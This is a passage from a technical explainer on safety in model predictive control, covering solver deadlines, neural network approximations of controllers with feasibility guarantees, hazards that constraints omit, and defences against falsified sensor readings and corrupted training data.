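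A controller also needs a rule for cycles in which the solver returns no usable solution in time. *Remote Tube-based MPC for Tracking Over Lossy Networks* (2024) suggests treating a late solution as a lost message, which its tube controller can already tolerate. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, propose a different rule for a motorway driving planner. Each new plan keeps the first 200 milliseconds of the old one, which lets the solver take up to 180 milliseconds in difficult cases instead of the usual 30, but the car always reacts 200 milliseconds late. They also propose adding a second planner with a different solver on a separate computer, but have not tested either idea in an experiment.

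### Neural networks in place of the solver

Some machines need commands faster than a solver can compute them. The impact wrench needs a command every millisecond, but solving its optimisation problem took 116 milliseconds on average, even on a desktop processor. The developers trained a neural network to copy the controller, using 1.5 million solved examples. On the same processor, the network took 0.24 milliseconds on average and 1.64 milliseconds at worst.

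A network trained to copy the controller calculates a command directly from the state. A bounded final layer can keep the command within the actuator's range, but the network does not check the predicted outputs against their limits. Any guarantee for the outputs has to come from how closely the network copies the controller.

The wrench's network stayed within 2 per cent of the exact controller's commands throughout 97.99 per cent of 35,000 simulated runs. The developers calculated with 99 per cent confidence that the true share is at least 97.1 per cent. Because these figures only compare commands, they don't establish how often the hammer stays within its 12-millimetre limit, which was a soft constraint even in the original controller.

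In a separate simulation of 40 blows, the network and the exact controller both stayed within the hammer's limit, while a conventional speed controller repeatedly broke it. The hardware test was much weaker evidence, because the network ran for only about one second and the conventional controller also stayed within the limit.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, build the copying error into the design. They allow the network to differ from the predictive controller by at most 0.05, a tenth of the input's range, and give the controller margins for an input error of that size. The training points then have to be close enough together to keep the error below 0.05 everywhere between them. The network may be off by 0.01 at each training point, and the outputs of the network and the controller may change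 by at most 3.5 and 3.15 per unit of distance. The largest permitted distance d to the nearest training point follows from

0.01 + (3.5 + 3.15)·d = 0.05, so d ≈ 0.006

For a simulated reactor whose state consists of four concentrations, this took 6.4 million training points. Halving d would take about 16 times as many.

Alsmeier and colleagues proved that under these conditions, and some smoothness requirements on the controller, the network inherits the controller's recursive feasibility with probability one. They did not prove that the reactor meets all the conditions. The figure of 3.15 is an estimate from 10,000 points, and the controller's output might change faster elsewhere. The nearest training point also has to lie in the same smooth region of the control law, which close spacing alone does not ensure.

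In 100 simulated runs totalling 16,000 steps, neither the network nor the exact controller violated a limit. The network's largest error was less than 0.001, and the permitted error was 0.05. If the starting points had all been random, 100 runs without a violation would still be compatible with violations in up to about 3 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee that no run will violate a limit therefore depends on the theorem and its conditions.

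Another approach corrects the network's answer afterwards. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) add a layer that repeatedly approximates the constraints by linear ones near the current answer and moves the answer towards satisfying them. They proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, each repetition reduces the squared violation by at least a fixed factor. Enough repetitions can therefore make the violation as small as the engineer wants, but it may never reach exactly zero.

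The layer was tested on a simulated vehicle that had to steer around an obstacle. The table gives the largest constraint violations over 100 starting positions, with HardNet++ measured after 500 repetitions. DC3 is an earlier correction method, and the last column shows results for a network whose constraints were enforced only through penalties during training.

| Constraint | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalties only |
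|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Speed and turning limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Distance from the obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ had the smallest violations of the input and obstacle limits, but its errors in the equations of motion also matter for safety. The layer checks the obstacle limit at the planned positions, which the real vehicle will not follow exactly.

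In *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, Wu and Drgoňa (2026) train a network inside a simulation of the plant. Every training run that satisfies the limits with a margin also makes a small neighbourhood of states safe, and a finite number of these neighbourhoods can cover a closed and bounded set. They conclude that enough training runs guarantee feasibility, but describe this as an existence result. Their proof also treats the old neighbourhoods as unchanged when new data arrive, although retraining changes the network. In one simulation, a robot crossing maps with random obstacles collided less often when it had trained on more maps, and after training on 1,000 maps it had no collisions on 1,000 new ones.

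### Limits that leave out the hazard

A controller can satisfy all its constraints and still cause an accident that they don't cover. Conrad and Schildbach searched their motorway planner for hazards that remain when every component works as intended, the kind addressed by the standard ISO 21448. The planner keeps a safe distance from the car in front but ignores the car behind, whose driver is responsible for that gap. If the planner brakes hard, a car following too closely may hit the vehicle. Conrad and Schildbach suggest penalising hard braking and accounting for the distance to the car behind.

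The planner also covers only the next six seconds, so it does not account for a stationary queue just beyond that horizon. The remedy is to cap the car's speed so that it can stop within the horizon. The cap is the available braking deceleration multiplied by six seconds, which is 173 kilometres per hour with braking of 8 metres per second squared and about 32 kilometres per hour on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.15.

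Such an omission contributed to a fatal crash in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Limits that are sensible one at a time can also be unsafe together. Suppose the heater's vessel may be up to 95 per cent full when cold and up to 80 degrees above the surrounding air, and the liquid expands by 0.1 per cent per degree. At both limits, the liquid would need 95 × 1.08 = 102.6 per cent of the vessel, so it overflows. The engineer needs a limit that links the two quantities:

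fill level × (1 + 0.001·y) ≤ 100

At 80 degrees, the vessel may then be at most 92.6 per cent full.

These combinations are hard to find because there are so many. Conrad and Schildbach propose simulating only pairs of extremes, with everything else at normal values. For ten quantities, that would be 180 cases instead of 1,024. Their candidates include the strongest permitted side wind on the most steeply banked road, and the slipperiest road with the softest tyres. Simulations still have to confirm that these pairs are dangerous, and the method could miss a hazard that needs three extremes at once.

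### False measurements and false training data

An attacker who can alter the thermometer's readings can cause the same failure as the faulty thermometer. The controller's records would show the vessel at 80 degrees and the solver satisfying every constraint. In the best-known case of falsified plant readings, the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the monitoring systems received recordings of normal operation.

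Corrupted training data can have a similar effect. If someone alters the heater's recorded temperatures so that b appears to be 1.0 instead of 1.2, the fitted model underestimates the heat and the vessel exceeds its limit. Testing the model on another part of the same recording would not reveal the problem, and a safety margin calculated from that recording would be too small. A new test with a separate, trusted thermometer would reveal it in one step, because 5 kilowatts would add 6 degrees instead of the predicted 5.

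Methods for detecting accidental faults offer some protection. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* presents a method that estimates the current sensor's error while the electrolyser runs and compensates for it, without a model of the device. The method does not address an attacker who chooses plausible false readings. Some false readings are consistent with a healthy plant, as the example of the heater with the draught shows.

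Independent measurements are a stronger defence. With three thermometers, the controller can use the middle reading. If two show 83 degrees and a falsified one shows 80, it still uses 83. This fails if the attacker can falsify two of the readings, for example because two thermometers share a network connection. A safety trip's separate thermometer helps for the same reason, as long as the attacker can't falsify its reading too.

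A controller can also test whether its readings are live by adding small random changes to its commands. An extra half kilowatt should raise the heater's next reading by 0.6 degrees, and a recording from another day would not show that rise. But the test also makes the vessel 0.6 degrees hotter, so the controller has to stay that much further below its temperature limit.
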